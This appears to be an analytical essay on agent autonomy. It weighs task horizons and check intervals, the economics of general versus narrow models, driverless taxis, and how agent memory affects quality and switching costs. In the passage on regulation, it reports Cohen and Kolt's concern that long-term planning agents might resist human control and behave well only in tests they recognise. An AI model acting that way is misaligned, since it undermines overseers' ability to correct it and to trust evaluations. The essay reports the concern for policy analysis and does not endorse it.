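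The best interval between checks depends quite heavily on how much an hour of lost agent work matters compared with an hour of a person's time. If it matters only a tenth as much, the best interval rises from 2.1 hours to 6.8. Longer stretches of work also take longer to check. If a check takes six minutes plus three more for every hour of work it covers, the best interval stays the same, but the extra three minutes per hour remain however good the AI becomes.

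All these intervals are in human working time, so an agent ten times as fast as a person would finish 2.1 hours of work in 13 minutes and then need somebody's attention.

### What people actually hand over

Most stretches of agent work are much shorter than that. In Anthropic's Claude Code data from early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. METR's estimate for Anthropic's best model at the time was nearly five hours.

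Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If ability had been the only constraint, they should have jumped with each new model. The comparison with METR's figure is weaker evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have involved tasks near the limit of what the model could do.

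In newer figures, the longest sessions are longer but the median is about the same. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median session of one minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 and a 99.9th of 94. The median understates how much long sessions matter. In a thousand such sessions, the shortest 500 would run for at most 500 minutes in total, while the longest 50 would run for at least 590. The longest 5% of sessions therefore take up more running time than the shortest half, and probably account for a larger share of what customers spend on tokens.

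People may also hand over short tasks because the AI does worse on their work than on METR's tasks. Naam, a technology writer, compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's data. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and because some of the tasks employees handed over may have been impossible for anyone. A large gap is still likely, because METR's tasks are well defined and need no knowledge of a particular company's code, whereas a request from a colleague often depends on months of shared background.

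In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The two reports are compatible because the intern works under human direction, while the 46% counts only tasks finished without help. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

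### What is a longer task worth?

The value of a long horizon depends on whether the customer could have split the job. Suppose an eight-hour job divides into eight one-hour pieces, and a person needs ten minutes to explain and check each piece. An AI limited to one-hour tasks then takes 80 minutes of the person's attention, while an AI that can do the whole job takes ten. The longer horizon saves at most 70 minutes, and somewhat less if checking the pieces catches mistakes early. But when a job can't be split in advance, such as the search for an intermittent fault whose cause is unknown, the longer horizon is worth the whole eight hours.

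There is little direct evidence on price. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, is built from paid freelance programming jobs, so each task has a market price. METR notes that a job's price did not correlate with the AI's success rate, although price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need. One of the time horizon study's main authors still doesn't know why. If this result holds more widely, AIs with short horizons can already do some expensive jobs, and developers may be able to raise their customers' earnings without lengthening the horizon.

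Spending inside OpenAI shows strong demand for agent work. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. But OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, and these totals don't measure task length, since ten agents on one-hour tasks can cost as much as one agent on a ten-hour task.

### Limits on horizon

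The simplest limit is a cap on running time. In January 2026, a cap of 45 minutes would have interrupted about one Claude Code turn in a thousand. If the agent had kept notes on its progress, the user could have restarted it by typing "continue". Overnight work would suffer much more, because an agent with a six-hour job would stop after 45 minutes and wait until morning. The cap also limits task length less each year, because faster agents fit more work into 45 minutes.

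Many customers would choose a cap on spending anyway, to avoid a large bill from an agent that keeps working without making progress. A cap of, for example, three times the normal cost of a job would rarely interrupt useful work. A cap does more harm when a developer sets the same figure for every customer, because the largest jobs would run out of money just before they finished, after the customer had paid for most of the work.

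A forced stop makes the agent wait for a check after a fixed amount of work. The formula for check intervals gives a rough estimate of the time this adds. With a 16-hour horizon, a stop after every hour's worth of work raises the combined time for checking and lost work from 5.6 minutes per hour to 7.3. With a 64-hour horizon, the combined time rises from 2.8 minutes per hour to 6.3. The increase can never exceed the six minutes that a check takes, so by this estimate forced stops add little time.

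Forced hourly stops look much more burdensome to a firm that has plenty of agents and few people to supervise them. If each check takes six minutes, a supervisor with hourly stops can cover ten hours of agent work in an hour. If she could check at the best interval instead, she could cover about 21 hours with a 16-hour horizon and about 43 with a 64-hour horizon. Hourly stops therefore cut the work she can cover by about half at the shorter horizon and about three quarters at the longer one. How much customers would resent forced stops depends mainly on whether their supervisors' time or their agents' time is in short supply, and as agents get cheaper, it will increasingly be the supervisors' time.

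Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made a very different proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well those plans serve a goal over a long period. They worry that such an agent would have reasons to resist human control and might behave well in tests that it recognised. Because their rule applies to the planning horizon, it would not stop anyone from selling an agent that does two weeks of programming in three hours and was trained only on outcomes up to the end of the job.

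Most buyers of code and reports would therefore lose little. Buyers who want results years away would lose more, such as a subscription business that wants an AI to keep customers for a decade or an owner who wants one to run a company.

The distinction is harder to maintain for work that the AI can't speed up. A sales campaign or a clinical trial takes months because customers and patients take months to respond. An AI that ran a whole trial would have a task length, a running time and possibly a planning horizon of a year or more, so a ban on planning that far ahead could rule out the product. Developers might avoid this problem by training the AI on milestones that people judge along the way, such as whether it has recruited suitable patients by March. The sponsor would then be worse off only where those judges failed to foresee how the AI's work would affect the trial's outcome.

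## Generality: one system for many kinds of work

Besides a long horizon, an AI that ran a whole clinical trial would need a wide range of skills to recruit patients, write to regulators, order supplies and analyse the results. The range of a system's skills is its generality. A model and a product built on it can differ greatly in generality.

Model generality is the range of work a model could do with the right instructions and tools. Deployment generality is the range of work that a product's maker allows and equips the product to do. For example, an airline might build a refund assistant on a model that can also write software, translate Finnish and explain tax law. The airline gives the assistant access to bookings and payments and instructs it to decline requests unrelated to refunds, which few passengers will mind. This assistant has very high model generality but very low deployment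 generality.

Many of the agents that firms were using in 2025 fit this description. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the strongest they could get. Across the study, 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of training their own version, and 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. They had bought a model with a very wide range of abilities and then blocked most of them, usually to make the product more reliable. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

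### Why makers of narrow products buy general models

Part of the reason is that many customers share the cost of training. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and 1,000 kinds of business use it. Each kind pays about $1 million towards the training, and few could get a comparable model of their own for that. Even specialised models usually draw on this shared investment. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that developers typically make them by training a general model further on one field.

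Skills also carry over between tasks, sometimes so strongly that a network can't learn a narrow skill without broader training. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network receives a string of ones and zeros and must work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The hard version involves 16 positions, which four easy versions divide into groups of four. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard examples, 27 learned the hard version within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on hard examples alone did. The networks trained on the mixture probably learned the four easy answers and then combined them, which is much simpler than finding a pattern in 16 positions at once.

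Michaud and colleagues admit that the puzzle is contrived. They also give the counterexample of a self-driving car, which doesn't need to learn from a huge body of text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but a buyer can't tell from it how often that happens in ordinary work.

### When a narrow system covers nine steps out of ten

Real jobs also contain steps that a narrow system can't do. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten consecutive steps, and a person needs ten minutes for each. A narrow AI can do all but the sixth, which involves a letter from a foreign garage that it can't read. As in the chaining model, a person checks only the last output of each run of AI steps, and each check takes four minutes. With the narrow AI, the person has to do the sixth step and make two checks, one after step five and one after step ten. A general AI does all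 ten steps and needs only one check.

| Who does the claim | Human time per claim | Claims per person per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 100 minutes | 0.6 |
| Narrow AI, with a person for the sixth step | 18 minutes | 3.3 |
| General AI | 4 minutes | 15 |

The narrow AI saves 82 minutes per claim compared with working by hand, and the general AI saves 96, so the narrow one provides 85% of the benefit. But an insurer with the narrow AI needs four and a half times as much labour per claim as a rival with the general one. If every insurer used narrow AI, they would all miss out on a fairly modest improvement, but an insurer that used it while its rivals used general AI might lose much of its business to cheaper competitors.

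The general AI doesn't have to be good at the sixth step. If it succeeds there with probability q and gets everything else right, the chaining formula gives an average of 4/q minutes of human time. When q is above 22%, that is less than the narrow AI needs, though the formula leaves out missed mistakes and the cost of failed runs.

The example also assumes that the person knows in advance which step to expect. Often she won't, and will have to read the file before she can help. If each step has a 2% chance of falling outside the narrow AI's range, 18% of ten-step jobs will need a person, compared with 87% of hundred-step jobs. Customers who hand over longer tasks will therefore want more general systems too.

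### A catalogue of specialists

A narrow AI that can't read a letter could send it to a translation service instead of a person. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) based a model of advanced AI on this kind of arrangement and called it comprehensive AI services. He started from what AI systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks, and rejected the usual assumption that a superintelligent system would resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. In his model, people could automate one task after another, including the research that produces new AI, without building one system that does everything. The collection of services would be general even if each service was narrow. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't require them.

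Drexler's argument weakens the case for generality that rests on unexpected steps. In the insurance example, a translation service would remove both the ten minutes of human work and the extra check. But something has to recognize that the letter is in Portuguese, choose the service and interpret the translation. That coordinator needs to understand a wide range of problems, even if it solves few of them itself.

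Software developers have started to use general models for this job. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model, one of the most capable available, stays in charge of a programming task and passes the easy parts to a small model on local hardware. Spending on the frontier model fell to a third of its earlier level, and the system solved as many tasks as before. Even with the small model also billed at commercial prices, the total cost was 38% of the original. The system still depends on a general model, so Drexler's picture fits the products of 2026 better than it fits the models they run on.

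*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that small models could take over more of the work. It counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. Its main point is that an agent's instructions and software already confine a large model to a few repetitive tasks, so the owner pays for abilities the agent never uses. A small model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run. With a few hours of extra training, it can also learn to answer in the only format the agent's software accepts, whereas a general model occasionally uses another.

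The NVIDIA researchers estimated that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents. They based these figures on their judgment of what each agent does and did not test them by replacing any models.

The NVIDIA researchers also discuss two serious objections. One is that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that extra training can bring the small model up to the required standard, and that agents break problems into parts too simple to need much general understanding. The other is that a company serving one general model to everybody can keep its computers busy, while a specialist model may go hours without a request. Suppose the specialist would cost a twentieth as much per request if both models ran at full capacity. If its computers are busy 5% of the time and the general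 model's 70%, the specialist is only 30% cheaper, and if its computers are busy less than 3.5% of the time, it is more expensive. The researchers concede that this question is still open and depends on the case.

### Price and quality

Since 2025, tests have mostly favoured small or specialised models on fixed procedures and general models on open-ended questions.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a fixed procedure. The researchers had an agent review budget requests in a simulated company. A frontier model got 97.3% right and cost $0.22 per request, while a small model with the same surrounding software got 75% right. The researchers then had another AI rewrite the small model's software. The new software gave the model a fixed plan and fewer tools, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. The small model then got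 98.3% right at 8% of the frontier model's cost.

This was one of the best results in the study, which tested three small models on each of seven business tasks. The tailored software clearly helped in 16 of the 21 combinations, but the small model caught up with the frontier model in only seven. The software helped most when every request followed much the same steps. A product with low deployment generality can therefore often use a cheaper model, because its maker has already done some of the thinking.

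The price of the model may still matter less than its mistakes. Suppose each failed budget request costs the firm $10 to put right, and the small model costs the same to run with either version of the software:

| Model | Running cost | Cost of failures | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $0.22 | $0.27 | $0.49 |
| Small model, original software | $0.02 | $2.50 | $2.52 |
| Small model, tailored software | $0.02 | $0.17 | $0.19 |

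Switching to the cheaper model without tailoring the software would multiply a firm's costs by five. If the tailoring cost $20,000, it would pay for itself after about 67,000 requests. A firm with a million requests a year should therefore tailor its software immediately, while one with 2,000 should keep paying for the frontier model. When AI does the tailoring, as in this experiment, it takes fewer requests to recover the cost, so better general models may increase the number of specialised ones.

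Other results on fixed procedures are similar. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports near-frontier quality at about a hundredth of the cost from small models trained on one procedure, such as booking travel. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a small model trained for legal work scored best overall at extracting terms from contracts, ahead of frontier models. The extra training or tailoring seems essential. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, found that small models usually fail at narrow production tasks without it. After training on 11,600 recorded decisions by a larger model, a small model agreed with the recorded decisions 91% of the time, while the larger model agreed with its own earlier decisions only 73% of the time. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, though, because the small model can reproduce the larger model's mistakes.

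Specialised models do worse when questions vary. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested scientific reasoning in real experimental settings, and 24 general models averaged 37.3% while four science models averaged 25.0%. The general models may have been larger or better trained, so specialisation need not be the cause. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) made a closer comparison, between a general model and a version of it with extra medical training. The medical version was worse at understanding medical jargon and more overconfident. In *PsychiatryBench*, a medical model called MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 82% on writing management plans, compared with 96% for the best general models.

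The most heated dispute is over whether general models outperform two clinical assistants that doctors already use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that three general models did better than both. The final version, published in June 2026, reached the same conclusion with newer models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the reaction. Critics pointed out that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training. The researchers had already added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians to address this problem. Physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer also preferred the general models, though they may have been responding partly to fluent writing. A rival study found OpenEvidence ahead, but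 the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

Doctors' use of OpenEvidence is better evidence about demand. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, even though general models are readily available. One paediatrician told Spichak that he prefers it partly for its layout and references. Another doctor looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. Doctors may therefore want a narrow product for reasons largely unrelated to whether its underlying model is narrow.

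### What firms buy

Firms use cheap models less than the price difference would suggest. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Open models, which anybody can download and adapt, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability but processed less than 30% of tokens. Pan and colleagues suggest a reason: for most of the teams they interviewed, the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the wages of the nurses or engineers whose time it saved. The three teams that chose open models had either very large workloads or data they couldn't legally share.

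But buyers don't always pay for the most capable model. On OpenRouter, programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. Buyers seem to pay for general ability when mistakes are expensive and the work is varied, and to favor low prices otherwise.

Few firms combine several specialist models. In the 2025 data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that by April 2026 only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models. That figure is limited evidence for generality, because an application with one narrow task, such as translating menus, has no use for a second model. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of agents used several models, though some teams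 kept an old model only because a new one had broken their software.

Firms' spending on finished products favors specialized systems more than their spending on models does. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), firms spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications. Some of those applications are general chatbots, but many do one job for one department.

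### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best evidence that customers will buy full execution autonomy without much generality. Waymo's cars decide when to brake, turn and change lanes without anyone's approval, but they only carry passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week. RAND's growth model cannot represent such a product because it makes AI general and autonomous at the same time.

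Waymo also limits where its cars go, and in November 2026 it had to tighten the limit. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. There had also been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May. After the November order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance.

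Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (some other reports count 15). If a fifth of rides in those five areas used a freeway, and half of those passengers would accept a slower route, Waymo would lose a tenth of its rides there and none elsewhere. The loss would be worse for trips that take much longer without the freeway. A passenger who can reach the airport in 25 minutes by freeway will probably call a human driver rather than spend 50 minutes on side streets.

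The construction closures also show that even a narrow task includes unexpected situations. A driverless taxi has to understand cones, flares and a police officer waving traffic to one side. Waymo can afford to develop a system that handles all of this because it can spread the cost over so many similar trips. At half a million rides a week, a system that cost $1 billion a year to develop would add about $38 to each ride, and at a tenth of that volume it would add $385. Few office tasks are repeated that often. An office manager may do 30 different things in a week, none of them often enough to justify a system of its own, so the success of driverless taxis doesn't imply that narrow agents could take over her job.

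### How far agents have spread

In early 2026, agents were still concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. Sales, finance, customer service and the other fields each accounted for no more than a few percent. This suggests that customers don't want a single system for every kind of work, because if they did, agents should by now be common in many occupations.

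The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* goes further in its headline than these figures allow. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so it counted jobs with many steps many times. If a programming job takes 50 calls and any other job takes five, programming could account for half of the calls with only 9% of the jobs. Pan and colleagues counted agents instead of calls and found a much wider spread. Their survey covered 26 fields, and builders named finance and banking (44%) almost as often as technology (48%), with corporate services close behind at 42%. (One agent could serve several fields.)

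Agents probably reached programming first because programmers built them for themselves and can easily test the results. Anthropic expects other industries to follow. If they do, the same few models will serve more and more occupations, but each agent need not handle more kinds of work. A bank can use one agent for loan documents and another for fraud alerts, each with its own tools and permissions, without needing an agent that can do both.

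### Who would pay for a limit

Some people who worry about losing control of AI find limits on generality attractive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors on the narrow AI experiments suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to inspect. They add that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people might keep more control with a collection of narrow tools.

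Their experiments also show why such systems are hard to make from general models. The parts of a network that support one skill often support others. When the researchers removed the parts that seemed irrelevant to one version of their puzzle, a little retraining could often partly restore the network's ability to solve a version they had meant to remove. Extra training that pushed the network to use fewer connections made the removal much more thorough, at least on the puzzle.

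Another physicist, Anthony Aguirre, would restrict a combination of properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he calls for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The essay's website defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would not allow such systems until someone could guarantee that they were secure, but he would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. His rule would permit a Waymo car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general adviser that leaves every action to a person. Developers could give up whichever property their customers would miss least, so this rule should cost much less than a ban on any one of the three.

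The cost also depends on whether the rule applies to products or to models. If it applies to products, the airline's refund assistant is already narrow, so nothing changes for the airline. Large firms with separate departments would lose little, since each department could have its own agent. A small shop owner who does the accounts, advertising and hiring herself would lose more, because she wants one assistant for all of it. Makers of general personal assistants would also lose more. But the general model would still exist under a rule about products, and anyone with access to it could equip it for wider work.

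If the rule applies to models, the airline can't use a general model for its refund assistant and has to find a narrower one. An airline with millions of refund requests could afford one and might even save money. People with unusual needs would pay the most. At $20,000 for a specialised system, a firm with 2,000 requests a year would pay $10 per request in the first year, compared with $0.22 for the frontier model in the budget experiment. Software companies could share the cost among customers with the same problem, as they do for contract review, but nobody is likely to build a model for a rare disease or a language with few speakers. Frontier model developers would lose their main commercial advantage, the ability to serve everybody with one training run. Some workers would gain, including the person who would still be paid to read the Portuguese letter.

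Neither version of the rule would achieve much if it applied to each service separately. A company could connect a hundred narrow services to one coordinator and give its customers a general system in which every part complied with the rule.

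## Memory: what is kept and who gains from it

Users push for memory because even an assistant that can do many kinds of office work is tiresome if somebody has to tell it every morning who approves the invoices. Suppliers push for it too, because a user who has taught an assistant a hundred such facts will hesitate to start again with a rival.

### Four kinds of memory

A language model retains nothing between calls. At each step, the agent's software sends the model a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. This text must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once. Nearly everything people call an AI's memory is a way of choosing what goes into that text, except for learning that changes the model itself.

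| Kind | Where the information is | How it reaches the model | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes | The context window or a scratch file | The software includes it in each call | One task |
| Stored files and profiles | A folder or database for one user or project | The model opens a file, or a search program pastes in passages | Until someone deletes it |
| Shared memory | A folder open to several users or agents | The same way, subject to permissions | Until someone deletes it |
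| Learning in the weights | The numbers that training adjusts | It affects every answer | Until further training changes it |

A long task eventually fills the context window. Context editing frees space by deleting old tool results, such as the contents of a file the agent read an hour ago. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary.

Stored files work much like a colleague's handover notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an agent that checks its memory folder before starting a task, opens any files that seem relevant (such as a refund policy), does the task and writes down what it learned. On a long software project, the first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session reads them at the start and updates the log at the end.

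Other products search old conversations for passages that resemble the new question and paste them into the context, a technique called retrieval. In the discussion of Seth Herd's April 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Gwern said he thought ChatGPT's 2025 memory upgrade worked this way, with a written summary of the user added. He thought so because users found that ChatGPT either had access to a detail from another session or didn't, whereas training a model on their conversations would probably have given it vague information about all of them.

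Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes shared memory with permissions. A company can give all its agents a common store that they can read but not change, and each user a private store that agents can also write to. A log records which agent and session produced each entry.

A developer can put knowledge in a model's weights by training it further on new examples. That knowledge takes up no room in the context window, but the extra training can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training a version for each user is also expensive. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that a personal version can run only on the machines that hold it, so the supplier can no longer send each request to whichever machine is idle.

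### How much memory adds

Agents can hardly work without notes on the current task. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) removed short-term memory from two agents that operate phone apps, and both agents' retention scores fell to zero on 40 tasks.

Above that minimum, the gains are smaller, and some of them come from deleting stored material. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports Anthropic's September 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long search tasks. Context editing, which deletes stale material, improved performance by 29% alone and by 39% with a memory tool. If both percentages have the same baseline, the memory tool added about 8% (1.39/1.29 − 1), and context editing accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. These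 are a seller's internal tests, and Anthropic gave no result for the memory tool without context editing, so the tool might add more than 8% to a product that lacks both.

Stored memory should matter more when work continues from one session to the next. The researchers behind *AstroMemBench* (2026) tested this on simulated spacecraft operations, with the same 2,240 test items for each set-up:

| Memory system | Fall in score when a new session starts |
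|---|---|
| None beyond the conversation | 62 points |
| Retrieval of old passages | 29 points |
| Mem0, a program that extracts facts and looks them up later | 12 points |

Retrieval and Mem0 scored about a point apart within a single session, but Mem0 led by about 16 points after a restart. A buyer who tried both in one session would have missed that larger gap. An ordinary user would probably lose far fewer than 62 points, because the tasks are designed to depend on earlier events.

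Recalling a fact is also easier than acting on it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which early sessions constrain later ones. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in another. Agents with nearly perfect scores on older recall tests did poorly on these tasks. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested reminders in simulated customer service. A second AI kept notes on the job and prompted the first when they seemed relevant, which improved results in all three fields tested. When the second AI gave advice without keeping notes, results for airline customers were worse than with no advice.

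Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured whether experience makes an agent better at similar tasks. They ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start every time, then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system gained 25.4% simply by keeping the whole conversation in its context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck to early mistakes, for example in a task involving a database with cryptic column names, which changed halfway through. The models in this study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest, but the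 results suggest that a bigger context window can be worth more than a dedicated memory product.

Anthropic's customers report much larger gains. The online retailer Rakuten credits memory in managed agents with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less waiting. Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports 30% faster verification. Anthropic chose these examples to sell the product, and it gives no starting error rate. Rakuten's improvement would be very valuable if its agents had been getting half their jobs wrong, because the error rate would have fallen to 1.5%, but it would hardly matter if they had been getting only one job in a hundred wrong. Some of the benefit may also be saved labour rather than better work. Netflix's agents, for instance, now carry corrections from one session to the next, so people don't have to update the agents' instructions by hand.

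For consumers the gain may be modest. Gwern noticed no clear large benefit from ChatGPT's upgraded memory, and some drawbacks.

### A better rival may not be enough

Memory benefits suppliers even when it doesn't improve answers, because it raises switching costs, which are whatever a customer loses by changing supplier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises the standard theory, in which firms first spend money to attract customers, then profit from those who find it hard to leave.

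Suppose a user's assistant has a rival that charges the same price and is worth $3 a month more to her. Her current assistant knows two years' worth of detail about her work. Teaching the rival the same things would take her five hours, which she values at $20 each. If she expects to use the new assistant for two years, switching would gain her $72 but take $100 worth of her time, so she stays. Her supplier could charge $1 a month more than the rival without losing her.

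| Time to teach the rival | Cost to her | Months before switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $100 | 33 |
| 2 hours | $40 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | $10 | 3.3 |

The stored context will keep her from leaving only if it is useful, because she could also switch without teaching the rival anything. If the old assistant's memory saves her only $1 a month, she would lose $24 over two years and gain $72 by switching, so she would leave. If Gwern's lukewarm verdict was typical, ChatGPT's memory can't have kept many people from leaving in 2025.

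By early 2026, rivals were acting as if it did. On 2 March, Anthropic extended memory to its free plan and promoted a way to import context from other assistants. Memory had been available to paying customers since October 2025, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). To import context, the user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it knows about her, and then pastes that list into Claude. Anthropic promises in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that importing takes less than a minute, and reminds readers, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work".

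Google followed on 26 March, announcing a similar prompt for Gemini and a way to upload a whole chat history as a ZIP file (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026). The tools were not available to business accounts, users under 18, or people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. British users got them on 29 April (PPC Land, *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*, 2026).

In the example, the user would switch if an import cut the time she spent teaching the new assistant from five hours to thirty minutes. But a summary of her preferences may leave out much of what made the old assistant useful, and a file of old chats helps only if the new assistant can find the right passage in it.

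These tools reduce lock-in mainly for other companies' customers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time and Gemini had 750 million monthly users, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground*, so Google had more to gain than to lose from easier switching. Anthropic, however, also lets people export their memory from Claude. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, according to its help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

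The idea that memory keeps people from leaving an assistant is still mostly theoretical. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that stored memory raises switching costs and concentrates the market, and that a right to move one's data weakens both effects. *The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts that leaving an assistant will feel like a "cognitive amputation". Neither paper measures whether users with more stored context leave less often. For older online platforms, *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites research that links lower switching costs to higher customer turnover, and a study that disputes whether this always holds.

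The import tools created a good test of whether memory had been keeping users from leaving. If it had, long-standing ChatGPT users should have become much more likely to leave after March 2026. The change should have been smaller among new users, who had little stored memory to lose. OpenAI could check this in its own records.

### Does AI need to learn on the job?

Herd argued that developers would add memory because it is profitable. He compared an AI without memory to a person with severe amnesia who keeps all her old skills but can't form new memories. She could do simple office work from written instructions, but her employer would have to foresee every difficulty and write it down. Even in data entry, an ordinary worker learns which mistakes are common and which two fields people tend to swap. An AI without memory also has to work out the same hard step each time, and the customer pays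 for the computation again.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument two months later, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He called continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, a huge bottleneck, and rejected the common view that AI would transform the economy even if progress stopped that day. He thought large companies were slow to adopt AI because the models couldn't do what a normal employee does, not because their managers were stodgy. He had run into these limits while spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for producing his podcast. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about a solution.

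Agents have since become a large business even though their weights are still frozen, which counts against the strong form of Patel's claim. But their success is concentrated in programming, where a new agent can recover much of what a human colleague would remember by reading the code, the tests and the history of changes. In other work, such knowledge may not be recorded. For example, a producer's sense of which clip will interest an audience is rarely written down.

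Written preferences can make up for some of this. A sponsor's message alongside Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes how Patel's team uses an agent called Grok Bot. The agent compares his notes with the transcript of a rough cut, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him clips to review. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality. But the job is close to the one that had frustrated him a year earlier, and the agent does it without updating its weights.

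*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Compaction and memory files both require a model to write a summary for a later copy of itself, so training models to write better summaries improves both.

Agents are still poor at working out lessons for themselves. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2026) gave models a series of mystery stories to solve by asking questions. Seeing earlier solutions clearly helped only one of the five models with a new story. In another test, the researchers taught each model a calculation and then changed the inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when given an explanation and code, but only 6% when given just the answer to the earlier problem. All seven models in that test did much better with the explanation. An employer who writes good instructions can therefore get a lot from a system that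 learns little by itself, but somebody has to know the method and have time to write it down.

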